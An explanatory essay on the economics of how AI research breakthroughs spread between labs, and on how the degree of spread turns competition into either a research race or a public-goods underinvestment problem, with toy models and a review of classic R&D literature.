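# How the Spread of AI Breakthroughs Between Firms Makes Competition a Race or a Public-Goods Problem

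## What does it mean for an AI breakthrough to spread between firms?

An AI breakthrough is a research advance, such as an algorithm, a training method or a new capability, that improves what a firm's best AI system can do. Part of it usually reaches the firm's rivals eventually. How much reaches them, and how soon, affects what the research is worth to the firm that paid for it. If rivals get very little, the first firm to make the breakthrough keeps the profit, so firms race to be first. When nearly all of the breakthrough reaches rivals, a firm may do better to let another firm pay for the research and then use the result.

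In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek published its own method for such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and put the model online for anyone to download. xAI, Anthropic and Google released their own reasoning models in February and March.

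Reasoning models were a large advance. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 74 percent on a single try at the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 12 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

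A year after the announcement, anyone with enough hardware could run a model about as good as o1. On the same index, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and a reasoning model that Alibaba released for download in July 2025 at 145.8, with overlapping error ranges. OpenAI gave away a somewhat weaker one in August. By then rivals had the breakthrough, but OpenAI was already selling a better model, GPT-5, which scores 150.

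### What spreads, and to whom

"AI diffusion" more often means adoption, or more people using AI, than the spread of a breakthrough from the firm that made it to firms that build competing systems. Schneider and Mittelsteadt mean adoption when they urge, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, that AI spread beyond the leading labs to other firms, schools and government. Adoption and diffusion between developers can have opposite effects on the leader. A hospital that starts using o1 is a new customer for OpenAI, while Alibaba, by training an equivalent model, becomes a new competitor. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone run the model) promotes both adoption and diffusion between developers.

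Several things can spread between developers, including the idea itself. For example, DeepSeek's algorithm has the model answer each question 16 times, scores the answers by a fixed rule, such as whether the final number is right, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A competent team can build this algorithm from the paper.

Another is the bare knowledge that something works. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm, but it did publish graphs showing o1's accuracy rising smoothly with more training and with more time spent on each answer. A rival that sees such a graph knows where to put its researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect and notes that several labs followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute (the processing power used to build a model). It is hard to tell how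 much of that speed came from OpenAI's example. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 every major lab was already publishing research on letting models compute for longer when answering, so some of the apparent spread was probably independent discovery.

A trained model can also spread, either as weights or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs, it scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, close to R1's 79.8. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9. Distillation does not require the original model's weights. Anthropic, for example, has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms of training on the answers of its model Claude.

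Breakthroughs also spread when researchers change jobs. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI takes along a lot of knowledge that nobody wrote down, including which experiments failed.

### Why everyone can use the idea but not the chips

Economists call a good rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it. An hour on an AI chip is rival because two firms cannot both use the whole chip at once. DeepSeek's algorithm is non-rival because a hundred labs can use it without leaving less for DeepSeek. Excludability is often the owner's choice. OpenAI, for example, decided not to show users o1's raw chains of intermediate steps, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. The raw chains would have made good training material for other firms.

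A public good is non-rival and non-excludable, as DeepSeek's algorithm became when it was published. Most AI models only partly qualify. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call language models quasi-public goods because one model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per person, but its owner can still charge for access or refuse it. Rivalry and excludability can also be used to classify what passes between developers, with compute added for contrast.

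| Resource | Can many firms use it at once? | Can the first firm keep it from rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea or method | Yes | While it stays secret |
| Knowledge that something works | Yes | Until the firm shows its results |
| Trained model | Yes, if each has hardware to run it | Mostly, by selling answers and keeping the weights |
| Skilled researcher | No | In part, through pay |
| Compute | No | Yes |

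The last row limits the value of the others. Even if a lab had learned on the day of o1's release exactly how OpenAI built it, the lab would still have needed the chips and time to run the training, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. A free idea does not close that gap, because the richer firm can use it too.

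In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj use two terms from innovation economics: appropriability, a firm's power to control the knowledge it creates, and complementary assets, the other things it needs to profit from that knowledge, such as compute, non-public training data and the means of serving a model to customers. They expect that secrecy and patents will fail as lasting barriers in AI, but that control of complementary assets will keep the market concentrated. If they are right, few firms might be able to do much with the knowledge even if it spread almost completely.

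### Spillovers, business stealing and free riding

A spillover is a benefit that others get from one firm's research without paying for it. DeepSeek's published algorithm was a spillover to every other lab, including richer ones. Spillovers make research less attractive to the firm that pays for it, because others get part of the return.

In business stealing, by contrast, a firm's advance takes profit from its rivals, which is a gain to the firm but not to the industry. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch AI models by changing a line of code. A model near the frontier lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other firms took about four fifths of the lost share. Buyers on OpenRouter switch more readily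 than a large company with a negotiated contract, so these figures describe the part of the market where firms compete hardest.

A firm free rides when it spends less on research because it expects to get rivals' findings anyway. A lab that could count on copying the next o1 within weeks would have little reason to fund the search for it. In practice, followers have not been able to rely on copying alone. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they received rivals' findings complete and ready to use.

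### Three ways to measure diffusion

The simplest measure of spread is the diffusion parameter, θ, which is the fraction of a breakthrough's usefulness that each rival obtains without paying for it. If an advance adds 10 points to its maker's system and θ is 0.6, every rival gains 6 points. At θ = 0 rivals gain nothing, and at θ = 1 they gain as much as the maker. Above some value in between, firms would rather wait than be first.

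The diffusion rate δ is the fraction of a follower's capability gap to the leader that leaked knowledge closes each month. If the gap starts at 10 points, δ is 0.2 and the leader doesn't improve, the gap is 8 points after one month and 6.4 after two. Real leaders keep improving, so a follower can constantly absorb knowledge and still never catch up.

The most common measure in practice is the calendar lag, the time between any leader first reaching some score and the follower reaching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates this lag for downloadable models and, in June 2026, put the best of them 3.4 months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward gap is longer than the lag if the follower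 is improving more slowly than the leader.

Estimates of how far followers lag depend on what is measured. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or eight index points. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The figures presumably differ because new models arrive in jumps, so points don't convert to months at a fixed rate. The lag also varies by skill. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its estimates, put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. All these figures are measured from public releases, but labs hold models back before selling them, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a delay between a firm's internal capabilities and those its rivals can observe. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4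 had finished training 218 days before its release. A follower four months behind the best public models may therefore be considerably further behind the best unreleased ones.

More basically, a lag reflects a follower's overall position, including its own research and chips, whereas θ and δ concern only what it got from others. A lab could trail by only four months because knowledge leaks fast, or because it is good at research and learns nothing from anyone.

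There is no standard definition of diffusion, and researchers use very different ones in their models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats every efficiency gain as available to all developers (θ = 1 with no delay), but acknowledges that this is a simplification because firms can keep innovations to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) distinguishes between compute, progress shared by all developers, and technology specific to one developer. It finds that the developer-specific part is large enough that diffusion may be slower than people often assume.

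θ is useful for reasoning about incentives, but it packs several quantities into one number. Half of a method today and the whole of it after a delay can give the same θ, if the delay uses up half of the breakthrough's commercial life. In a market where a model loses half its revenue share in twelve weeks, a delay of a few months matters a great deal. The value of θ also depends on the recipient. Google, with its own chips and thousands of researchers, can get more out of a leaked training method than a start-up can, so a single θ for "each rival" is at best an average.

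### Races, and the two standards for judging them

People use "race" in two senses, which often occur together but don't have to. In the first, firms race when each spends more or moves faster, to be first, than they would all choose jointly. In the second, a firm races when it speeds up because a rival has. The opposite of a race in the first sense is a waiting game, in which each firm would rather another made the breakthrough.

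Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a competition that is a race in one sense but not the other. Three labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing a risk of catastrophe. With illustrative numbers, they pass through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, while a rule chosen for their joint benefit would take 69. That is plainly a race in the joint-choice sense. Yet if one lab slows down slightly, the other two do not change speed. Their response depends on the size of the prize relative to what each lab keeps even if it loses. With three labs, rivals also slow down when this ratio is above three and speed up when it is below three, and Gan's baseline is exactly three. By contrast, in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, from the University of Chicago, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution,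 according to a summary by UChicago Harris, the university's public policy school.

Firms may hurry without either sense applying. Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that many people could be building AI very fast even if going fast is not each one's best selfish move, because they might be mistaken about the prize.

Whether the pace of research is too fast depends on the standard used. The industry optimum is the research effort that maximises the firms' joint profit. The social optimum also counts the effects on users and everyone else. Suppose a breakthrough costs $60 million and earns its maker $100 million, of which $80 million comes out of rivals' profits. The maker gains $40 million, so it will go ahead. The firms together lose $40 million, since only $20 million of the earnings is new to the industry. If users gain $70 million from better or cheaper models, society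 gains $30 million overall, so the breakthrough is worth making even though it lowers the firms' joint profit.

Gains to users on that scale are plausible in AI. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that competition between models of similar ability passes most of the new value to users. It cites a Chinese open-weight model that sells for $1.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Gan's 69 months is the optimum for the industry alone. Including what users lose by waiting would shorten it, and including what people with no stake in any lab would lose in a catastrophe would lengthen it.

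## How can one parameter turn a race into a public-goods problem?

The $60 million breakthrough paid off for its maker but lost money for the industry, because $80 million of its earnings came out of rivals' profits. With diffusion, rivals receive part of the advance and keep more of their customers, so the maker takes less from them. They also benefit from the advance without paying for it. With enough diffusion, the maker's research helps its rivals more than it hurts them, and the firms together would want more research than each will pay for.

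A small model shows where the flip happens. It is only a device for explanation: its numbers are arbitrary and describe no real lab.

### The model

Each of N firms chooses x, its probability of making a breakthrough, and pays cx²/2 for it. Each equal increase in x costs more than the last. With c = 100 and all amounts in millions of dollars, raising x from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.5, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 costs 3.5. The effects of breakthroughs add up, so if two firms succeed, both breakthroughs affect every firm.

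A firm that makes a breakthrough gains v from its better system. Each rival gains θv, where θ is the diffusion parameter. The firm also takes (1 − θ)b of profit from each rival, where b is the amount it would take if nothing spread. The profit it takes shrinks as θ rises because customers have less reason to leave a rival that has more of the same advance.

A firm raises x until the cost of a little more probability, which is cx per unit, equals what that probability brings in:

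private marginal gain = v + (N − 1)(1 − θ)b

This expression omits the rivals' gains of θv because the firm doesn't receive them. It also omits rivals' own breakthroughs because they affect the firm whatever it does.

If the firms chose x together, they would count the gains to rivals. They would ignore business stealing, since whatever one firm takes another loses:

industry marginal gain = v[1 + (N − 1)θ]

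Subtracting the industry's gain from the private one leaves (N − 1)[(1 − θ)b − θv]. When this is positive, firms do more research than they would jointly choose, which is a race. When it is negative, they do less, which is the public-goods problem. It is zero at

θ* = b/(b + v)

The expression in square brackets is the net harm that one firm's breakthrough does to a rival, which loses (1 − θ)b and gains θv. At θ* the loss and gain cancel, so a rival's success neither helps nor hurts a firm. One could therefore, in principle, find out which side of the threshold an industry is on without measuring θ, by checking whether firms' profits fall or rise when a competitor makes a breakthrough.

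The threshold θ* depends on how much business there is to steal, b, compared with how much new value a breakthrough creates, v. If b and v are equal, θ* is 0.5. If b is nine times v, firms race as long as less than nine tenths of each breakthrough leaks. If there is nothing to steal, because the firms serve separate markets, any leak makes them do too little.

### Three firms, from no diffusion to full diffusion

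Take three firms with v = 10, b = 15 and c = 100. The threshold is then 15/25, or 0.6.

| θ | Effect of a rival's breakthrough on a firm | x each firm chooses | x the firms would choose jointly | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −4.0 |
| 0.3 | −7.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | +5 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| 1 | +10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.5 |

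With no diffusion, a breakthrough gains a firm 40, made up of 10 in new value and 15 taken from each of its two rivals. Each firm therefore chooses a breakthrough probability of 0.40, four times the 0.10 that the firms would agree on. Each expects to lose 4 as a result, whereas under the agreement each would expect to earn 0.5. A firm that stopped its research alone would do even worse, with an expected loss of 12, because its two rivals would each still have a 0.40 chance of a breakthrough.

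With full diffusion, a firm can't use a breakthrough to take profit from its rivals. A breakthrough is worth 30 to the industry, but the firm that pays for it receives only 10, so it chooses 0.10, while the firms would jointly choose 0.30. This is the usual public-goods problem. Each firm still earns 2.5, but would earn 4.5 if they could all agree on 0.30.

The firms' profits are highest at a θ of about 0.81, well above the threshold θ* of 0.6. At θ*, firms do the right amount of research for the industry, given how much spreads. Above it they do too little, but more diffusion also makes each breakthrough worth more, because more firms can use it. Between 0.6 and about 0.81, this gain outweighs the loss from doing too little research. With these numbers, firms that could agree on θ, but not on each other's research budgets, would choose to let much of their research spread.

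### What the number of firms does

The number of firms, N, affects the gap between the private and the joint choice only through the factor N − 1. Adding firms therefore worsens the race when little spreads and the underinvestment when nearly everything does, but it doesn't move the point where one turns into the other. With no diffusion, two firms would each choose 0.25 and five firms would each choose 0.70, while the joint choice stays at 0.10. With full diffusion, each firm chooses 0.10 however many there are, but the joint choice rises from 0.20 for two firms to 0.50 for five.

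This holds only if v and b stay the same as firms enter, and they may not. Suppose a winner can take 30 in total from its rivals, however many there are. With three firms, b is 15 and the threshold is 0.6, but with seven, b is 5 and the threshold falls to 0.33. Going from three firms to seven would then turn a race into a public-goods problem in an industry with a θ of 0.5.

Gan's model has a business-stealing term with the same factor of N − 1. It also allows for dilution, since the prize is a smaller part of the industry's total value when there are more labs, but the extra rivals outweigh this. With Gan's illustrative numbers, each lab puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. Stealing explains only part of that increase. Gan also divides a fixed total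 danger among the labs, so each lab takes less account of the danger it adds when there are more of them. If every lab instead brings a fixed danger of its own, the stealing term peaks at three labs and then declines. The outcome therefore depends on how entry changes the market and the danger, as well as on the number of firms.

### Adding users

So far we have assumed that firms keep all the value they create. In practice, firms with similar systems compete on price, and users get part of the benefit. A simple way to include this is to let a firm keep v(1 − eθ) instead of v, and a rival θv(1 − eθ) instead of θv, with users receiving the rest. The parameter e measures how strongly price competition reduces firms' share once rivals have the same advance.

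There are now three marginal gains to compare:

- to the firm: v(1 − eθ) + (N − 1)(1 − θ)b
- to the industry: v(1 − eθ)[1 + (N − 1)θ]
- to society: v[1 + (N − 1)θ]

With e = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, they are as follows. Dividing each by 100 gives the corresponding choice of x.

| θ | Firm | Industry | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 29.5 | 13.6 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 15.4 | 22 |
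| 0.8 | 12 | 15.6 | 26 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 |

At full diffusion, a breakthrough is worth 5 to the firm that pays for it, 15 to the three firms together and 30 to society. The firm therefore does less research than would be best for the three firms together, and only one sixth of what would be best for society.

In the row for θ = 0.6, each firm chooses 0.19, the firms would jointly choose 0.154, and the best level for society is 0.22. The firms are racing, since they invest more than is best for them jointly, but they still invest less than is best for society. With these numbers, this happens whenever θ is between about 0.55 and 0.70. Executives in such an industry could correctly complain that competition forces them all to spend more than is good for them, but an agreement to spend less would leave the public worse off.

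Two assumptions in this version affect how wide that range is. The first is that users get nothing when θ is zero. Even a monopolist usually leaves its customers some benefit, and allowing for that would make underinvestment by society's standard more common. The second is that a breakthrough doesn't endanger people outside the industry. One that does is worth less to society than the last column suggests.

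Zhang and colleagues find the same ordering in a model they fit to OpenRouter sales. Two equal developers face a research frontier that advances by itself. Each month, each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a new version at the frontier or lets its current version age. When a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each competing developer releases four times a year. A cartel that maximised their joint profit would release three times. A planner who also counted buyers' gains would release twelve times, or six if the planner gave those gains a lower weight that fits observed prices better. At a cost of 4 percent, the figures are 1.5 for competitors, 1.3 for the cartel, and three or four for the planner.

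Competition in this game is therefore a mild race by the industry's standard but well short of what buyers would want. However, both developers get the frontier without doing any research and decide only when to release. The game also has no stable solution in simple strategies at costs between 1 and 3 percent, because each firm's best reply keeps changing in response to the other's.

By one calculation in the same study, a developer that improves its model takes 74 cents of rivals' profits for every dollar of benefit that buyers get and the developer can't collect. When Zhang and colleagues account for downloadable models catching up, the 74 cents falls to 51. Proprietary rivals have less profit to lose when a cheap alternative already serves more of the market, so more diffusion shifts competition away from racing and toward underinvestment, as in the small model.

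### Duplicated discoveries and the waiting game

Treating breakthroughs as additive is convenient but often wrong. For example, several labs worked on reasoning models at the same time, and the second lab to find the same method adds much less than the first.

Suppose instead that the three firms seek the same breakthrough, a second discovery adds nothing, and chance decides which firm was first if several succeed. With no diffusion, each firm now chooses about 0.32, while the joint choice is 0.08. At full diffusion, each chooses 0.08, while the joint choice is 0.19. Both the race and the public-goods problem still occur, but the threshold between them rises from 0.60 to about 0.67. Some of each firm's effort now goes into being first, which adds nothing for the industry, so it takes more diffusion to stop the race.

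Duplication also gives firms a reason to wait for each other. In the original model, a free-riding firm does too little, but its effort doesn't depend on how hard its rivals are trying. When a single discovery is enough for everyone, it does depend on that. At full diffusion, a firm whose two rivals do nothing chooses 0.10. If each rival has an even chance of success, the firm chooses only 0.025, because there is a three-in-four chance that at least one rival will succeed. Each firm would then prefer the others to go first, a situation economists have long studied outside AI.

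### Timing

The model doesn't include time, so a rival gets its share θ immediately, whereas *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, uses a monthly diffusion rate.

A delay still corresponds to a value of θ. If a breakthrough's value halves every twelve weeks, θ is at the threshold of 0.6 when a rival gets all of the breakthrough about nine weeks late. If the value halves once a year, θ reaches that threshold at a delay of almost nine months.

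Both lifetimes are realistic for some part of what a lab produces. Twelve weeks fits the sales of a single frontier model on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that a developer loses the capability lead it carries from one model to the next much more slowly, with half gone after roughly 12 to 17 months. A four-month delay is therefore long for an advance whose value lies in one model's sales and short for one that improves everything the lab builds afterward. Because a lead shrinks partly through diffusion itself, the slower estimate doesn't measure how long a breakthrough would have stayed valuable if rivals had learned nothing.

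Timing matters in another way when firms can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to advance at every moment. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so the model is on the race side of the threshold by assumption. Yet the firms can sometimes sustain a slower pace, because each knows that the other would see it speed up and could respond. Firms in the one-shot model can't respond to each other, so that model may overstate how much firms race when they can observe their rivals.

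### Unequal firms

Labs differ in how much of their research they share. Suppose one of the three labs is fairly secretive, so that only a fifth of what it finds reaches the others, and another publishes everything. With the original numbers and no price competition, the secretive lab chooses 0.34, while the firms would jointly want it to choose 0.14. The lab that publishes everything chooses 0.10, while they would want 0.30. An industry can therefore have a race and a public-goods problem at the same time, and a policy that slowed every lab equally would make the public-goods problem worse.

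Labs also differ in what they have to gain and lose. A start-up with few customers has little business to lose to a rival, so others' advances hurt it less, and it may benefit from their leaks. For a large incumbent, b matters more. A rival's breakthrough may therefore help the start-up and hurt the incumbent, even if both receive the same share of it.

### How firms respond to each other

In the original model a firm's choice doesn't depend on its rivals' choices, so no firm ever speeds up because another has.

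It is not clear whether real labs would respond to a rival's advance by spending more or less. Zhang and colleagues show that in their estimated market, a rival's better model reduces how much more a developer earns by improving its own. This holds for any model with less than 68 percent of the market, and the largest share they observed was 47 percent. On that evidence, a rival's advance should discourage spending. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, make what looks like the opposite assumption, that a rival's advance either increases the proportional gain from a firm's own progress or leaves it the same.

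The two are compatible, because one concerns dollars and the other percentages. Suppose a rival's release cuts a lab's profit from $100 million to $60 million and raises the payoff from the lab's next improvement from 10 to 12 percent of profit. In dollars, that payoff falls from $10 million to $7.2 million, so a lab that spends money to make progress should now do less. But if making progress mainly means risking the whole business, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lab should do more, because the business is worth less and the proportional gain is higher. Real labs both spend money and take this risk.

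### Published AI models with a similar parameter

Gan solves the two ends of the range, where findings stay private or every lab publishes them at once. Private findings give a race, as at θ = 0. Full publication gives a different result from θ = 1. All labs then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead, and each lab's research brings everyone the same benefits of earlier arrival and the same danger. The labs settle at exactly the pace they would have agreed on. In the baseline, the share of compute that goes to research drops from 50 percent to 0.06 percent.

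No lab free rides in that result because research affects a lab's payoff only through timing and danger. Moving compute from customers to research leaves customers with less, but the payoff that Gan's labs maximise doesn't include lost sales. In the small model, each firm pays cx²/2 from its own budget and shares the results, so it underinvests. Actual labs also pay for their own research, so Gan's full-publication case probably leaves out a real reason for them to do too little. Gan doesn't solve the case of partial diffusion, but describes how a lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest.

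Other economic models of AI have an explicit parameter but address a different question. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer decides how much to disclose, and γ sets how much disclosure lowers a newcomer's cost of adapting its own model. When γ is small, the established developer can be more open and still keep its customer. The trade-off is between openness and customer retention, whereas the small model compares research effort with a joint optimum.

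In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the losers of a race receive a fraction of what the winner gets. A larger fraction gives firms less reason to cut safety in order to win, much as a higher θ weakens a race. But the firms choose only how careful to be, not how much to spend on research, so sharing can't make them do too little research.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation affects the whole economy, covers only underinvestment. Users can scale down the returns to research that decision-makers take into account, to represent benefits that spill over to others. Investment then always falls short of the optimum, because the model has no competing labs that would invest more to take business from each other.

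The forum post *how do open ai models affect incentive to race* considers one closed developer competing with a free model. Customers pay only for the difference in value between the two. Suppose the free model is worth $6 a day to a customer, the developer's current model $10, and a planned upgrade $13. The developer can charge $4 now and $7 after the upgrade, a gain of $3. If the free model's value rises to $8, those prices fall to $2 and $5, and the gain is still $3. If it rises to $12, the current model earns nothing and the upgrade earns only $1, so the developer has less reason to build it. Better free models either reduce the incentive to upgrade or leave it unchanged.

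A reader of the post objected that a lab might have motives besides profit and might push the frontier forward reluctantly, only because a free model is about to take its customers. Diffusion would then speed that lab up. The small model cannot produce this effect, because effort in it always falls as θ rises and a firm cannot protect itself from one breakthrough by making another. Whether the objection matters in practice depends on how many labs would slow down if nobody were catching up with them.

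## What did earlier economics find about research races and free riding?

Economists have already studied both ends of this range. Work from around 1960 implied that private firms do too little research, while models from around 1980 implied that competing firms do too much.

### Why firms might do too little

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which is expensive to create and cheap to copy. If a firm sells a discovery to a customer, the customer may pass it on. If the firm keeps the discovery for its own products, those products reveal part of it, and employees who leave take knowledge with them. Patents help only partly, because information is hard to define precisely enough to own. Selling a secret is also difficult, because a buyer can't tell what it is worth until the seller reveals it,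 and then has no need to pay.

Arrow expected firms to underinvest most in basic research, whose results serve mainly as a starting point for other research. If tests show that one metal resists heat, other inventors will try related metals. They ought to pay something for the hint, but no workable patent system could make them. Risk also discourages research. A firm can't insure a project against failure, because the insurance would weaken its reason to make the project succeed.

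Arrow also finds that, even without leakage, an inventor who can charge everyone for using an invention never earns more than the invention is worth to society. Suppose buyers take 10 units of a product at a price of 20, and one more unit each time the price falls by 1. An invention cuts the cost of making a unit from 20 to 17. In a competitive industry, where the price equaled the old cost, the inventor can charge a royalty of 3 per unit and earn 30 on 10 units. If the product sold at its new cost of 17, buyers would take three more units and the invention would be worth 34.5 to society. A monopolist that made the invention itself would gain only 17.25, because it sells fewer units and was already earning 25 without the invention.

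Arrow's inventor never does too much research, because nobody else is trying to make the same invention.

### Patent races

Patent-race models include rival firms but leave out spillovers between them. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each spend a sum at the start on the same invention. A firm that spends more makes the discovery sooner on average, but the date is random. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize.

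If h is a firm's rate of discovery per year, a is the combined rate of its rivals, r is the interest rate and V is the value of the prize on the day of discovery, a firm that spends x expects to earn

Vh/(a + h + r) − x

Raising h brings the invention forward, which benefits the whole industry. It also makes the firm more likely to beat a rival that would have made the same discovery a little later, which benefits only the firm. Each firm counts both benefits, so each spends more than the firms would jointly choose.

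To see how large the excess can be, suppose the prize is $100 million, the interest rate is 10 percent, and each $1 million of research adds 0.01 to the yearly rate of discovery. If total spending were $50 million, discovery would take two years on average.

| | Total spending ($ million) | Average wait (years) | Expected joint profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint choice | 22 | 4.6 | 47 |
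| Two rivals | 49 | 2.1 | 34 |
| Four rivals | 68 | 1.5 | 19 |
| Unlimited entry | 90 | 1.1 | 0 |

Each firm spends $24 million when two compete and $17 million when four do. Loury found more generally that a firm spends less when it faces more rivals, but the invention still arrives sooner because there are more firms. He also found that too many firms enter. When each extra dollar of research always achieves less than the one before, firms keep entering without limit, and their profits shrink toward zero.

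Loury's welfare comparison assumes that the prize equals the invention's value to society. If the invention in the example were worth $400 million to society and the winner still got $100 million, the best total spending would be about $53 million, slightly more than two racing firms spend.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum. In their model, firms can do research too quickly while taking too little risk. They also found that a monopolist sometimes gains by inventing before potential competitors do, because this preserves its monopoly. Arrow's monopolist had no such reason to hurry, because no other firm could enter its market.

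The two traditions disagree largely because they assume opposite values of diffusion. Arrow's main argument concerns knowledge that others can use without paying, as when θ is near 1. In a patent race the losers get nothing, as when θ is 0. But the royalty example shows that a race requires rivals from whom a firm can take the prize, as well as low diffusion.

A race also requires rivals who think they can still win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that even a tiny lead can end the contest if the follower has no way to overtake. The follower expects to lose and drops out, so the leader has no need to hurry. Competition continues when research has several stages and a follower can jump ahead at one of them, or when firms can't see exactly how much their rivals are investing.

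### One model with both results

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, put a diffusion parameter, β, into a model of two firms. With a low β the firms overinvest by the industry's standard, and with a high β they underinvest.

The firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Firm 1's cost of making one unit is

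A − x₁ − βx₂

where A is the cost before any research, x₁ is the firm's own research and x₂ is its rival's. At β = 0 the firm benefits only from its own work, and at β = 1 it benefits equally from both firms' work. Research costs each firm γx²/2, the same form of cost as in the small model. The firms choose their research first and then, knowing both firms' costs, each chooses how much to sell.

At the selling stage, a firm sells more if its own cost falls and less if its rival's cost falls, with its own cost counting twice as much. One unit of research by the rival lowers the firm's cost by β and the rival's by 1, so the firm's output changes in proportion to 2β − 1. The rival's research therefore reduces the firm's sales and profit if β is below one half and increases them if β is above one half.

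The same reasoning explains how much research each firm does. A unit of research raises the firm's own output in proportion to 2 − β, which is all that it considers when choosing alone. If the firms choose research together to maximise their joint profit, they also count the effect on the other firm's output, 2β − 1. The sum is 1 + β. Solving for the amount of research gives

separate choice: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

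joint choice: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

When 2 − β = 1 + β, which means β = ½, firms do the same amount of research whether or not they cooperate. Cooperating firms do more research only when β is above ½.

This illustration uses the market from the royalty example, with a = 30, A = 20 and b = 1, and sets γ = 2.

| β | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Price, separate | Price, joint | Profit per firm, separate | Profit per firm, joint |
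|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 21.4 | 22.5 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| ½ | 2.22 | 2.22 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 21.4 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 20.0 |

When no research spreads between firms (β = 0), they do more than twice as much as they would agree on, and an agreement to limit research helps them but raises the price. When all of it spreads (β = 1), they do little more than a third of what they would agree on, and an agreement to do more helps both the firms and their customers.

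Firms that choose their research separately charge the same price with no diffusion (β = 0) as with full diffusion (β = 1), because their unit costs fall by 2.86 in both cases. With no diffusion, each firm achieves the whole reduction itself. With full diffusion, each does half as much research and gets the other half of the reduction from its rival. Research costs rise with the square of effort, so each firm spends only a quarter as much. Free riding therefore avoids paying for the same improvement twice, but it also leaves the reduction at 2.86 when the firms could profitably reach 8 by choosing their research together.

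Even in the race at β = 0, firms do less research than would be best for society. A planner who also made the firms sell at cost would choose 3.33 units of research per firm, compared with 2.86 under competition. At β = ½, competing firms do exactly the amount of research that is best for the industry, 2.22 units each, but the planner would choose 8.57. The firms do too little because, as in the small model, they don't take buyers' gains into account.

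Letting the firms agree on output as well as research doesn't solve this. At β = 1 they would do more research, 5 units each instead of 4, because they could keep more of the gains. But they would sell 10 units instead of 12, at a higher price. For small β, separate research comes closest to the social optimum. The 1988 article got this ranking wrong, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum.

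The threshold of one half corresponds to θ* in the small model, but its value depends on the kind of competition. It stays at one half for any number of firms selling the same product. If the products differ, so that a rival's sale lowers a firm's price only half as much as the firm's own sale does, the threshold falls to one quarter because firms can take less business from each other.

Sharing research results is also different from sharing research costs. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, found that agreements to share both tend to benefit society when product competition is weak, when much of the research would leak anyway and when the research is basic. But if firms only let each other use their patents for free, innovation falls. In the example, this would move the firms from β = 0 to β = 1 while each still chose its research alone, and research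 would fall from 2.86 to 1.43.

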